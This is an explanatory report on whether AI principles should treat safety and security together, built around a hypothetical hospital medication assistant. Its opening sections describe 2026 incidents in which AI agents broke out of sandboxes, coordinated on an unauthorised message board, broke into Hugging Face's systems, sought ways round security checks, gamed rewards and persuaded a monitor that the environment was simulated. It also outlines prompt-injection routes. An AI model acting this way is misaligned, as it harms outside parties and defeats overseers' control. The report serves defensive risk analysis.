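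A security engineer might prefer to treat the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who has legitimate access and could abuse it. Several official statements suggest a similar view without using the word "insider". AISI writes that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Anthropic says it must now deal with the risk of its own models hacking out of its systems, as well as the usual risk of theft. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and established cybersecurity fundamentals. He did not describe the models as adversaries, but a company would also use these measures against a dishonest employee.

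Controls designed for employees may not work on models. A bank might require two people to approve a large payment because the second is unlikely to share the first one's motives. Two copies of the same model may well share motives, and hundreds joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours. Monitors that are themselves models can also fail. Anthropic found that one type of new monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. The company says its live monitors catch such behaviour reliably, but a hospital would be unwise to depend on a monitor that the model can persuade.

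A third option is to give these incidents their own category and name. AISI comes closest to proposing this. It calls them "unsanctioned agent behaviour" and sees a "shift in the risk landscape", in which harm can come from agents that exceed their authority as well as from people who misuse models. OpenAI writes of possible "loss-of-control incidents". An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot". The existing terms do not fit these incidents neatly. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", a phrase that combines the accident and the attack that the old distinction separates.

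Anthropic offers the best objection to a new category. It considers its incidents more severe than any it had reported before, but not a new kind of misalignment, because each involved a single model working on its assigned task, without coordination or attempts to evade oversight. That reasoning is good for Anthropic's incidents but doesn't apply to the one at Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents coordinated and many looked for ways around automated security checks. Even there, OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended, a problem researchers have known about for at least a decade. A separate category would be useful in a register of incidents that otherwise has only "accident" and "attack", but less useful to an engineer, who would still have to fix both the model's training and the network around it.

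### What the organisations changed

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all responded with both safety and security measures. In the table, a sandbox is an isolated computing environment, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Cyber tests of unreleased models; higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks | All related tests; internal access to the most capable models |
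| Isolation | More isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access | Stronger sandboxes; no internet by default in partners' cyber tests | Finer network controls, internet access only where justified |
| Monitoring | Mandatory when its most capable models use tools in training or tests | A live filter that blocks escape attempts and alerts a human | Live monitoring that can flag or block actions |
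| Models and tasks | Training to stop safely at impossible tasks and distrust unauthorised instructions | New tests for reckless behaviour; removal of training tasks that reward cheating | Checks that tasks are solvable by the intended route |
| Staff | Some moved to security, safety and alignment | About 150 engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, starting before the July incidents | None reported |

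Some of these measures would be hard to assign to either a safety team or a security team. Checking that a task is solvable is ordinary test design, but it also removes one of the main reasons the agents looked for a way out. Anthropic's move of about 150 engineers grew out of a security effort that began in April, so it was not a response to the July incidents. The company admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic had strengthened the defences around its own systems, but the break-ins began on systems belonging to others.

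OpenAI's account shows how a divided organisation can miss a problem even when several of its people have seen part of it. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the service that hosted the board. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. Their security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI restarted its tests. Within a week, agents had gained access to Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such warning signs.

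OpenAI does not say whether the team that noticed the agent in May worked on safety, so the case doesn't prove that a split between safety and security caused the failure. Warnings also get lost between two security teams. But the May team and the July responders each had information that the other needed. If the July responders had known that agents were sharing what they found, they would have had good reason to doubt that rebuilding the service was enough.

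The hospital could make the same mistake if its medication agent used the doctor's password. Security staff might reset the password and close the case, while the pharmacy tried to work out how a prescription had been issued from a locked record. Neither would learn that the agent looks for passwords when it gets stuck.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved the monitors. It now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also writing clearer rules on which teams must respond and who can stop a run.

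## Whether accidents and attacks belong under one heading

People who draft AI principles can put accidents and attacks under one heading or give each its own. This choice can affect whom an organisation hires, what it tests and whom it calls when something goes wrong, so the arguments on both sides are mostly about how the headings influence what people do.

### Arguments for a combined heading

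The simplest argument for putting accidents and attacks under one heading is that both can cause the same harm. A woman who takes methotrexate every day on an assistant's advice suffers the same poisoning whether the assistant misread her message or somebody planted text in it. A commitment that covered only one of these causes would leave her unprotected from the other.

This is a good reason for the promise to cover both causes, but it doesn't show that the same people or methods should deal with both. Firefighters put out a fire in much the same way whatever started it, but preventing electrical faults takes different measures from preventing arson. The argument also doesn't apply to attacks that injure no patient, such as theft of the model, though a combined heading would cover them.

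Attackers can also disable the measures that prevent accidents. Zhao quotes the safety engineers' slogan for this, "if it is not secure, it is not safe". Lin and colleagues give the example of an emergency shutdown mechanism, which can become a single point of failure if nobody protects it from tampering. In the hospital, an intruder who changed the stored dose from weekly to daily would make the dose filter pass the fatal draft and block the correct one. Similarly, Qi and colleagues point out that training a model to refuse harmful requests works on people who ask plainly and accept the refusal, but that a determined attacker will look for a way around it.

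The slogan goes too far. A filter that an intruder could corrupt still catches honest mistakes until someone corrupts it. The slogan is closer to the truth where a single failure would be catastrophic, because the filter's usefulness between attacks then counts for little. Zhao reads it more modestly, to mean that a security problem can defeat an argument that a system is safe. That gives safety engineers a strong reason to learn what their security colleagues know, but it doesn't make the two jobs one.

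People also often have to respond before they know the cause. Hugging Face had to lock out the intruding agents without knowing who had sent them. A pharmacist who finds three drafts for daily methotrexate in one morning should stop the assistant before investigating why it wrote them. If accidents and attacks were separate duties with separate telephone numbers, she might lose an hour deciding which number to call.

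This is hard to dispute, but it applies only to the first few hours. If a faulty update caused the drafts, the hospital can go back to last week's version. If planted text caused them, last week's version is just as vulnerable, and reinstalling it might erase the records that show how the text got in. The hospital can therefore use the same procedure to stop the assistant in both cases, but it needs a different procedure for each when restarting it.

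Finally, measures against accidents can conflict with measures against attacks. Supporters of a combined heading want one person to settle such conflicts, but combining the headings doesn't put one person in charge. One person in charge may also unknowingly favour the aim they were trained in, whereas two managers who disagree have to explain their reasons to someone.

### If a system could withstand any attacker

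In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Asilomar "Safety" principle, Conn (2017) quotes a more ambitious argument from Ian Goodfellow, then a research scientist at Google Brain and a co-author of early work on adversarial examples. Goodfellow argued that if engineers could stop even a malicious attacker from making an AI system do something undesirable, the system would be even less likely to do it on its own. Traditional security techniques would therefore offer "a concrete path to achieving AI safety".

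Let N be the set of situations that arise without an attacker, and A the set that an attacker can create. If every situation in N is also in A (N ⊆ A), then a system that behaves acceptably in every situation in A also does so in every situation in N. For example, an attacker who can write any message could write the hurried bilingual message, so an assistant that produced the right draft for every possible message would produce the right draft for that one.

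In practice, N is rarely contained in A, because engineers decide in advance what their imagined attacker can do. They may allow for a page of planted text, but hardly any would imagine an attacker who weakens a patient's kidneys between blood tests. Kidneys can weaken in that time without an attacker, making an ordinary repeat prescription dangerous. The argument also requires a language model that resists every attack, and no developer has made one. Resisting most attacks is not enough, because halving their success rate may leave honest mistakes as common as before, or make them more common, as adversarial training sometimes does.

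The meaning of "undesirable" is also a problem. An assistant that refused every request would stop everyone who wanted a wrong dose, but it would also leave a patient with epilepsy without her tablets. If the hospital specified the wrong behaviour, good security would only keep the assistant doing it.

Goodfellow's argument works much better for containment. A person trying to break out of a sandbox can try nearly everything an AI agent inside it can. A sandbox that withstood thousands of attempts by skilled human intruders would probably also have held OpenAI's agents, even though the agents had no hostile aim. A hospital could reasonably rely on the argument when deciding which records and networks the assistant can reach, but not when checking whether the assistant gets doses right.

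### Arguments for separate headings

Accidents and attacks call for different skills and evidence. Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems, puts attacks under "Security and Misuse" and unintended failures under "Reliability". *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) explains the split by calling threat modelling and quality assurance "different disciplines". A quality tester wants a failure rate over typical messages, whereas in security research, as Qi and colleagues note, one successful adaptive attack is often enough to discredit a defence.

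Khlaaf describes some AI researchers as borrowing a tool from the wrong discipline. They have proposed using bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report faults, to find harms, and would rank the reports with a scoring method from security. She objects that such scores are subjective and rate individual weaknesses, so they reveal little about a system's design. The hospital could pay for reports of a hundred faulty drafts and still not learn why the assistant can draft a daily dose of a weekly drug.

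But different skills do not always need different tests. Galdon Clavell and colleagues examine published results on whether an early version of GPT-4 disclosed personal data. The testers put an email address in the model's context and then tried to get it back. The model disclosed it in 0% of trials when they gave no example of such a disclosure, in 51% after one example and in 84% after three. The trials with no example were close to a test for accidents and those with three were a test for attacks, but the testers used the same measure for both.

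Another argument for separate headings is that people can usually share what they learn from an accident but may have to withhold the details of a vulnerability. According to Qi and colleagues, American officials often found it easier to share nuclear safety technology with other countries than nuclear security technology, because the latter could expose weaknesses in their own systems. Similarly, the supplier should warn every hospital if the assistant misreads messages in two languages, but should probably fix the filter before disclosing that a particular sentence gets past it. But security researchers publish vulnerabilities too, typically after the developer has had time to repair them, so the difference is mostly in when to tell people and whom to tell first, which a combined principle could easily allow for.

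Liability can also depend on what a third party intended. Qi and colleagues compare two companies under American law. The first installs no guardrails, and someone gets hurt when its model fails. A court could well hold that company liable. The second follows best practice, but users deliberately get around its guardrails and do harm with the model. A court might decide that those users broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The company could also argue that the industry has no settled practice for stopping such attacks, so nobody could have expected more of it.

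This is a reason for courts to ask about intent, but a weaker reason for drafters to put accidents and attacks under separate principles. An attacker's intent need not excuse a supplier that knew about a weakness and left it open. If intent were always an excuse, suppliers would have less reason to guard against attacks. A supplier that has clearly promised to guard against them would at least find the excuse more embarrassing to make.

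A combined heading also makes it easier to mistake success at one aim for success at both. If the GPT-4 testers had stopped after the 0% result, they could have reported that the model was "safe and secure" with personal data, and readers would not have known that the testers had tried no attacks. With separate headings, readers would have seen that the security section was empty. If this mistake is common, there should be signs of it in older industries and existing reports.

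### What older industries did

Nuclear power and aviation both separate safety from security. In nuclear power, each has developed its own laws and habits of sharing information. In aviation, according to Qi and colleagues, safety work largely consists of enforcing standards for aircraft facilities and procedures for operating aircraft. Security work includes screening passengers and cargo, reinforcing cockpit doors and putting air police on flights. The two need different expertise, resources and partners.

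So separate headings are workable, but neither industry has a combined heading to compare them with. Separation also seems to have drawbacks. In 2023, the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that the nuclear safety and security communities would benefit from working together more and sharing what they know.

Medical devices are a better test. American manufacturers already had to manage the risks of their devices under federal quality rules, and a hacker who changes the dose from an insulin pump is plainly a risk. Yet in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates the devices, issued guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity explicitly, and in 2022 Congress made this a legal requirement. Qi and colleagues conclude that both steps were necessary because manufacturers' risk assessments had not covered security.

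This history counts against a heading that mentions only safety and leaves readers to infer security. It counts less against a heading that names both, because the older rules didn't name both. Manufacturers may instead have overlooked attacks because devices had only recently gone online. Legislators still saw a need for a law eight years after the guidance named cybersecurity, so naming an aim may achieve little unless someone can enforce it.

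Qi and colleagues found a similar imbalance in Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 model. The word "safety" appears 299 times and "security" five times, and none of those five uses refers to the security of AI. They add that developers' reports from that period seldom discussed attacks systematically.

A word count is crude evidence, because a report can discuss attacks at length using words such as "adversarial" or "red teaming". One report from 2023 is also a small sample, and practice has changed since then, at least at Anthropic, whose 2026 system cards give prompt injection results by number of attempts. The medical rules and the Llama 2 report both suggest that people neglect security when they set out to write about safety, but neither shows how often people neglect one aim when the heading names both.

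### When the two aims conflict

A fire exit must let people escape and keep thieves out. Builders usually manage both by putting a push bar on the inside and no handle on the outside, which works because the thief is outside. Cockpit doors are harder to design because the dangerous person may be on either side. Airlines reinforced them after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

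The hospital's dose filter poses a similar problem. If the filter crashes, the assistant could carry on without it so nobody goes without medicine, but then an attacker who can crash the filter can get any dose through. If the assistant stops instead, the same attacker can cut off everyone's prescriptions. A better design would pass requests to a pharmacist to handle by hand, which is slow and works only if the hospital keeps enough pharmacists who can do it.

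Zhao mentions emergency maintenance passwords, remote diagnostic interfaces and update channels as safety mechanisms that can give attackers a way in. Many hospitals have a similar mechanism that lets a doctor open an unconscious patient's record without the usual permission. An intruder could use it too, and so could an AI agent that gets stuck on a locked record. Removing it would endanger patients, so a sensible hospital keeps it, alerts somebody when it is used and reviews the reason afterwards. The hospital accepts that an intruder may read a record before anybody reacts. This approach would be a poor one for opioids, because a review can't bring back a drug that has left the pharmacy. Emergency access should therefore let people open records but not approve prescriptions.

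Security engineers want to install a fix immediately, while safety engineers want to test any change first. Both have a point, because a fix can introduce new safety risks and new vulnerabilities, as Lin and colleagues note. Suppose the supplier has a fix for planted text, approval of a new version takes six weeks, and the hospital receives 1,000 messages a week. If planted text causes a bad draft for one message in 2,000, waiting for approval will lead to about three bad drafts. If the untested fix makes the assistant misread one more legitimate message in every 1,000, installing it now will lead to about six over the same six weeks.

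On these figures the hospital should wait, but the figures are uncertain. The rate of attacks could rise suddenly if someone posts the trick online, and the rate of new errors is a guess until someone runs the tests. The hospital could avoid the gamble by blocking pasted text for six weeks, which would annoy patients but leave the model unchanged. A single decision-maker helps most here, because two teams could easily spend the six weeks arguing about the fix.

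Openness can help both users and attackers. Lin and colleagues point out that methods for explaining a model's outputs help engineers find faults and detect manipulation, but can also reveal ways to attack the model. If the hospital tells its pharmacists that the assistant confuses weekly and daily tablets, they will check those drafts more carefully, but publishing the exact wording that causes the error would let an attacker copy it. The hospital can usually publish the warning at once and the wording after the supplier has fixed the fault. Keeping the wording secret for ever would be unwise, since attackers may find it anyway and other developers could learn from it.

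A watermark is a hidden pattern that marks text or images as the work of an AI system. It can keep people from accidentally mistaking machine-made text for human writing, but it is much less reliable against someone who wants to remove it. Qi and colleagues explain that for every watermarked document, another exists in theory with the same meaning and no watermark, and an attacker who knows enough about the system can exploit this. They say policymakers write rules suited to accidental confusion and then expect those rules to solve the problem of deliberate removal.

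The two aims do not really conflict here, because the watermark itself doesn't weaken security. The danger is that if the hospital used watermarks to tell the assistant's letters from doctors' letters, staff might wrongly assume that any letter without one came from a doctor.

### The renamed institutes

Zhao recounts that the British government announced its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023 to evaluate the risks of frontier models. On 14 February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute to emphasize national security and crime, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

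Reactions were mixed. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, from the same month, reports the concern that a narrow approach could leave out ethical problems such as bias in AI decisions. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned against rigid definitions that sort each problem into "bias" or "content". He worried that people would come to see AI safety as censorship, when it also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, said some safety work appeared to be continuing, such as preventing AI from generating child sexual abuse material. Sestito also thought that earlier efforts had been "largely ineffective anyway". If so, a new name would do little harm.

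The institute continued to work on unintended harm. Its 2026 report on agents that exceeded their instructions covers actions that no person wanted and treats them as a growing risk. Bias was the clearest loss, because a broad safety remit would cover it and a security remit would not. A model whose treatment advice changes with a patient's gender, as some models' advice did in the MedPerturb study, can harm people without any attacker.

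Qi and colleagues mention a panel on the US AI Safety Institute, convened by the National AI Advisory Committee, at which some participants worried about expanded definitions of AI safety and others replied that safety goals required a wider scope. The Commerce Department later renamed the institute, in June 2025, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security". The department still wanted the centre to assess cybersecurity risks and the risks of biological and chemical weapons, but also asked it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

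The effect of either name is hard to separate from the change of policy behind it. In February 2025, both governments had declined to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit that emphasised an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach. They might well have cut back work on bias even under the old names. Both countries kept their tests for dangerous capabilities, so the new names probably affected the minor parts of each remit more than the main ones.

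### Positions between one heading and two

Qi and colleagues argue that risk management must explicitly include both safety and security objectives, whatever people call them. Lin and colleagues likewise want one risk management framework that keeps the two distinct. A principle that followed this approach would have one heading with two named objectives, much like UNESCO's. It would cover the injured patient whether an accident or an attack caused the injury, and a reader could ask for evidence on each objective.

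A safety and security principle could cover accidents and attacks under one heading but set a different pass mark for each. Eticas already uses two thresholds within a single risk. Galdon Clavell and colleagues reserve the worst severity score for models that, in at least 60% of trials, reveal data a user has entered. For data memorised during training, they lower the threshold to 30%, because the user may not know that the data is exposed.

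Khlaaf would put threat modelling inside a wider safety assessment, so that a fatal dose appears there once, whatever caused it. The weakness of her method is that it ranks a hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity, and nobody can give a reliable probability for an attack that nobody has tried. She acknowledges that estimating likelihoods for AI systems is an open problem. An error that rarely happens by chance might therefore rank low until someone learned to cause it on purpose. Engineers could avoid this if they remembered to rank attacks by how easy they are instead.

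Zhao prefers to analyze safety and security together without merging the concepts, and draws on the Safety-Security Assurance Framework by Johnson and Kelly. Johnson and Kelly argue that the safety and security communities find it hard to cooperate partly because they differ in processes, information, language and professional philosophy. They would therefore let the two communities work fairly independently and exchange the right information through a planned process.

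This might have helped OpenAI, where the people who handled the July outage had not heard about the agents' message board. But somebody has to decide in advance what information to exchange, and may not have thought to include agents building a message board. A supplier with a dozen employees may not have two teams at all.

Another way to group risks is by the defences they share. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs safety with robustness, and privacy with system security. Its list of controls for AI agents applies across both pairs and includes filters on what an agent reads, checks of its plans against fixed constraints, limits on the tools it can use, detection of unusual behaviour, and logs that reveal tampering. Most of these could help with both the misread message and the planted text. Eticas follows a related rule for its tests, merging two risks that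 auditors would always test together and splitting one that needs two methods.

Grouping risks by the defences against them helps engineers see how much protection each control provides, but it would make a poor public promise. A patient wants to know whether the assistant might poison her, and has no reason to care which risks the same sandbox guards against. The groups would also change whenever someone invented a better defence.

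These proposals can be combined because they apply to different documents and different people. A published principle should name both objectives, while the hospital's risk assessment can start from harms and list attacks among their causes. The hospital's safety and security staff can keep their own methods and compare findings before each release. Two separate headings could work about as well if drafters gave them the same scope. In the Universal Guidelines the scopes differ, because the public safety guideline covers only physical devices.

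## What the commitment requires of engineers

To meet a commitment to safety and security, engineers have to work out what could go wrong with a particular system and how to prevent it. For the medication assistant, they have to define its purpose, find the ways it could hurt somebody by accident or through an attack, choose controls, test them, and keep checking until the hospital switches it off. Each step should produce something an outsider can inspect. Engineers can also produce impressive paperwork at each step without thinking, so it helps to know how to recognize when that has happened.

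### Conditions of use and losses

Engineers first state the conditions in which the assistant should work. Khlaaf takes this idea from makers of self-driving cars, who call the conditions a car is designed to handle its "operational design domain". A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city roads or in a storm. She adds that aviation regulators approve particular aircraft designs against particular requirements, rather than certifying vehicles in general. Nobody could assess a general-purpose language model for every task, so she wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

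Khlaaf's scheme for AI systems has five categories: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race and language, and assets such as data. The supplier of the assistant might write that it drafts repeat prescriptions for adults, for drugs a hospital doctor approved in the past year, from typed messages in five named languages or any mixture of them. The supplier might add that it does not handle new drugs, changes of dose, photographs or children. Khlaaf also lists possible roles for a "human in the loop", which include correcting errors, adding friction and being accountable. The supplier should specify which of these roles the pharmacist has, because a pharmacist who is there mainly to take the blame may not have time to catch wrong doses.

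A good statement of intended use is precise enough for software to reject messages that fall outside it, and a log of rejected messages is evidence that the software does so. "For use in health care under professional supervision" is too vague because it excludes almost nothing. Even a precise statement does not restrict attackers, who can send whatever the interface accepts, so it narrows the range of accidents engineers must consider much more than the range of attacks.

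The second document is a list of losses to prevent. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, define losses, whether inadvertent or intentional, to include deaths, pollution and damage to a reputation. The hospital's list might have four entries: a patient takes a dangerous dose, a patient goes without medicine, a stranger reads patients' messages, and a controlled drug reaches someone it was not meant for.

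*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes a method in which engineers identify the people with a stake in the system, and what those people value, before listing any losses. Otherwise the supplier may think only of its own losses, such as fines and downtime. Signatures on the list from, for example, a pharmacist and a patients' representative are some evidence that other people were consulted.

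### Hazard analysis

Many methods of hazard analysis examine how each part of a system could break, so they can miss accidents in which nothing breaks. In an example from the INCOSE slides, a spacecraft's software registered a landing too early and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Khlaaf argues that part-by-part methods suit hardware, which fails at random and at rates engineers can measure. Software fails because of its design, and AI models also fail because of what they have learned.

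Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for inadequate control instead of broken parts. They describe the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), a controller can be a person, a team, a computer program or an AI agent. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method's four steps for engineers trying it on a real project.

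The engineers first identify the hazards that could lead to the listed losses, then turn each hazard into a constraint. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. A draft on the pharmacist's screen with a dose no doctor has approved is therefore a hazard, because a tired pharmacist might not reject it, even though a careful one would. The constraint is that no such draft may reach the screen.

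The engineers then draw the control structure. A doctor sets the dose, the assistant drafts, the pharmacist approves or rejects, and the pharmacy dispenses. Feedback comes from patients' messages and blood tests. While drawing this, the engineers might notice that blood results go to the doctor but never to anyone who handles repeat prescriptions, which could kill the man whose kidneys have weakened.

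The third step is to ask how each command could become unsafe. It might be missing, wrong, badly timed or out of sequence, or last too long or stop too soon. If the pharmacist's approval is missing, a patient goes without tablets. If she gives it too early, she has not seen the latest blood test. If it stays in force too long, the pharmacy keeps dispensing a drug after the doctor has stopped it.

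Finally, the engineers ask why an unsafe command might occur. The pharmacist might approve daily methotrexate because her screen shows the new draft without the previous prescription, or because 200 drafts are waiting. The engineers then change the design and repeat the steps.

The analysis should let an auditor pick any control and find the loss it prevents, or pick any loss and find its controls. *E-LENS* (2025) gives this traceability as a reason to use STPA in certification. A superficial analysis lists "human review" beside every hazard. Length is little evidence of quality, since an automated STPA tool can generate thousands of candidate requirements for a single medical assistant. Doing STPA properly takes a lot of work and needs experts, so engineers mainly use it where losses are severe, as in aviation. A small supplier could reasonably start with the dangerous dose and leave milder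 losses for later.

### Threat model and joint record

A threat model for the assistant should cover at least four adversaries. The man who wants opioids can write whole messages and try again after each refusal. Whoever plants text on the arthritis website can reach many patients but never sees a draft. A dishonest employee may be able to edit the stored doses, and a thief may want the patients' messages or the model. If the assistant can take actions on its own, the engineers should add the assistant as a fifth adversary, since AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026 without anyone telling them to.

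A tester should be able to design attacks from the threat model. "Hackers may attempt prompt injection" gives a tester very little to work with, but "anyone can put a page of text, in any language, on a website that patients copy from" is enough to start. A threat model is also of little use if it avoids the awkward cases by assuming that everyone with a hospital login is honest.

Zhao lists STPA-Sec, the security extension of STPA, among the methods for analysing safety and security together. Engineers using it keep STPA's losses and control structure, but they also ask how someone could deliberately cause an unsafe command. The reasoning is that accidents and attacks both do damage by defeating the controls that keep a system within its constraints. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) likewise presents safety and security as control problems.

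With this approach, engineers do not have to predict every attack. Even without knowing how an intruder might tamper with the file of approved doses, they can see that a false entry would be fatal. But the analysis does not show how hard the attack would be, so they still need security specialists. They could also overlook theft, because a thief who copies the patients' messages leaves every command working normally. The analysis covers such theft only if someone put the loss of confidential messages on the original list.

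The engineers can then record, for each loss, how it could happen by accident and how someone could cause it.

| Loss | Accidental routes | Deliberate routes |
|---|---|---|
| A patient takes a dangerous dose | Misread message; scrambled file of doses; overdue blood test | Planted text; an intruder edits the file of doses |
| A patient goes without medicine | The dose filter crashes; the assistant rejects an unusual message | Someone floods the assistant with messages |
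| A stranger reads patients' messages | A technician copies the archive to a public folder | An intruder steals the archive |
| A controlled drug reaches the wrong person | The assistant confuses two patients with the same name | A man finds a message that gets past the guardrails |

Every cell needs an entry or a reason for leaving it empty. If the third column just repeats "cyberattack", nobody has thought about it.

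### Why likelihood ratings suit accidents better

Khlaaf rates each hazard by severity and likelihood. Severity has four categories, from minor to catastrophic, and the catastrophic category includes death. Likelihood has five, from improbable to frequent. "Occasional", for example, means a probability between one in 1,000 and one in ten. Engineers start with the worst combinations, add controls and then rate the hazards again.

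Suppose the assistant got the schedule wrong in three of last month's 1,500 methotrexate requests. At one in 500, the hazard is catastrophic in severity and occasional in frequency. Next month's error rate will probably be similar if the model and the patients stay much the same.

For an attack, the probability of harm has two factors:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Testers can estimate how likely an attack is to succeed by attacking the assistant themselves. But the likelihood that someone will try depends on what strangers know and want, and it can change overnight if someone posts a trick online. A hospital with no recorded attacks might rate one "improbable" the day before it happens. The rating can even increase the danger, because a hospital that believes attacks are rare may leave a weakness unfixed for an attacker to find.

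The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar view in its February 2026 guidance on medical devices. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, quotes the FDA as writing that it is "not possible to assess and quantify the likelihood" of a cybersecurity incident from historical data or modelling. Censinet recommends scoring each weakness by how easily someone could exploit it and how badly patients could be harmed. The planted text would score high on ease, since anyone can post on a website. A false entry in the file of doses would score lower if making it required a doctor's login.

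Scores for ease of attack are subjective too, a criticism Khlaaf has made of security scores in general. Accident rates also drift when patients or tablets change, so accidents and attacks differ only in degree here. But an engineer who rates an attack as if someone were already attempting it will at least avoid mistaking a year without attacks for evidence of protection. An assessment is hollow if it rates every likelihood as "low" without recording why.

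### Choosing controls

The table sorts the main controls by whether they serve safety, security or both. Many serve both, but not always equally well.

| Control | On the medication assistant | Serves | Hollow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | It can draft, but cannot approve prescriptions or edit stored doses | Both | It uses a doctor's login |
| Input checks | Software rejects unsupported requests and marks pasted text as untrusted | Both | A list of banned phrases |
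| Override | The pharmacist can stop the assistant at once | Both | A button nobody has ever tried |
| Logging | A record of each message, draft, check and approval | Both | Logs that an intruder can edit, or that nobody reads |
| Incident response | A rehearsed plan with one number to call | Both | A plan that names a manager who has left |
| Human approval | The pharmacist compares each draft with the last prescription | Mainly safety | An "approve all" button |
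| Fallback | Staff handle requests by hand when the assistant is off | Mainly safety, though it also limits attacks that cut off service | No spare staff |
| Access control | Only doctors can change stored doses | Mainly security, though it also prevents slips by other staff | A shared password |
| Protection of model weights | Few people can copy the model's internal numbers | Security | A locked original and an open backup |

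Engineers have to show that each control works, for example by trying to change a stored dose from the assistant's account and confirming that the attempt fails. They also have to check the controls together, because one can weaken another, as emergency access to records does.

### What the pharmacist's 90% is worth

Suppose the assistant makes 50 random dosing errors a month and the pharmacist catches 90% of them. She stops 45, and five reach patients.

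The 90% is an average over different kinds of error. Suppose 44 of the 50 are glaring, such as a tenfold overdose, and she catches them all. The other six are plausible, and she catches only one of them. An example is 25 mg of methotrexate a week for a patient whose doctor prescribed 10 mg, because 25 mg would be a normal dose for somebody else.

An attacker has no reason to cause glaring errors. If planted text produces 12 plausible errors in a month, the pharmacist will catch about two and miss ten. Those 12 errors would put twice as many wrong doses into patients' hands as 50 random ones. The attacker only needs to know what an ordinary prescription looks like, not the pharmacist's habits.

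A second pharmacist who also catches 90% of random errors would catch a smaller share of the five remaining accidents, because all five are plausible errors. If she has the same blind spots as the first pharmacist, she would catch about one of them, leaving about four rather than 0.5. She would also miss about eight of the attacker's ten.

The hospital needs a control that does not depend on how normal a dose looks. The dose filter can provide this if it blocks any draft that differs from the last approved drug, dose or schedule, even slightly. It would then stop a draft for 25 mg as reliably as one for 250 mg. Blocked drafts should go to a doctor, because if the pharmacist could release them, her judgement would again be the last defence.

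The drawback is that a patient whose dose has really changed will have to wait until a doctor updates the record. The filter is also only as reliable as that record, so the hospital must strictly control who can edit it and have a separate rule for overdue blood tests.

### Rules that software can enforce

A check of this kind is a symbolic guardrail, a fixed rule in ordinary program code rather than a trained behaviour or a second AI model that judges the first. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined how much such rules can do for AI agents that use software tools.

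One study began with 80 benchmarks for the safety or security of agents. In 61% of them, the designers gave the agent no safety or security requirements. In another 24%, they gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining "unsafe". Only seven benchmarks had requirements precise enough to check against an agent's actions.

Hong and colleagues then analysed the rules for three agents: an airline assistant, a voice assistant for cars and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant rules, or 74%. Nearly all of those needed only simple measures, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. Code could not enforce rules such as "do not make things up" or rules that required common sense.

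The proportion was lower for medical records, at 34 of 57. The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so the researchers used AI models to write one. They did this partly by sampling from 5,138 candidate requirements produced by an automated version of STPA. No medical expert reviewed the resulting policy, and a hospital's real rules might be easier or harder to enforce.

In the last part of the study, the researchers ran the agents with and without the guardrails. All the agents had the rules in their instructions, but without guardrails they broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. OpenAI's GPT-5, working on medical records through eight specific tools, broke a rule in 23% of ordinary tasks and in 62% of tasks where a simulated user tried to manipulate it. With more general tools, the figures were 39% and 78%, which suggests that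 limiting an agent's permissions helps even without guardrails.

With guardrails, the violations fell to zero, which is unsurprising because the researchers counted only violations that their code could detect, and the same code blocked them. More surprisingly, the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. The success rate rose from 59% to 67% on medical records and from 59% to 72% for the car assistant. For the airline assistant, the gains were too small to rule out chance. One explanation the researchers suggest is that a blocked agent receives an error message that identifies the rule it broke, and can then try something else.

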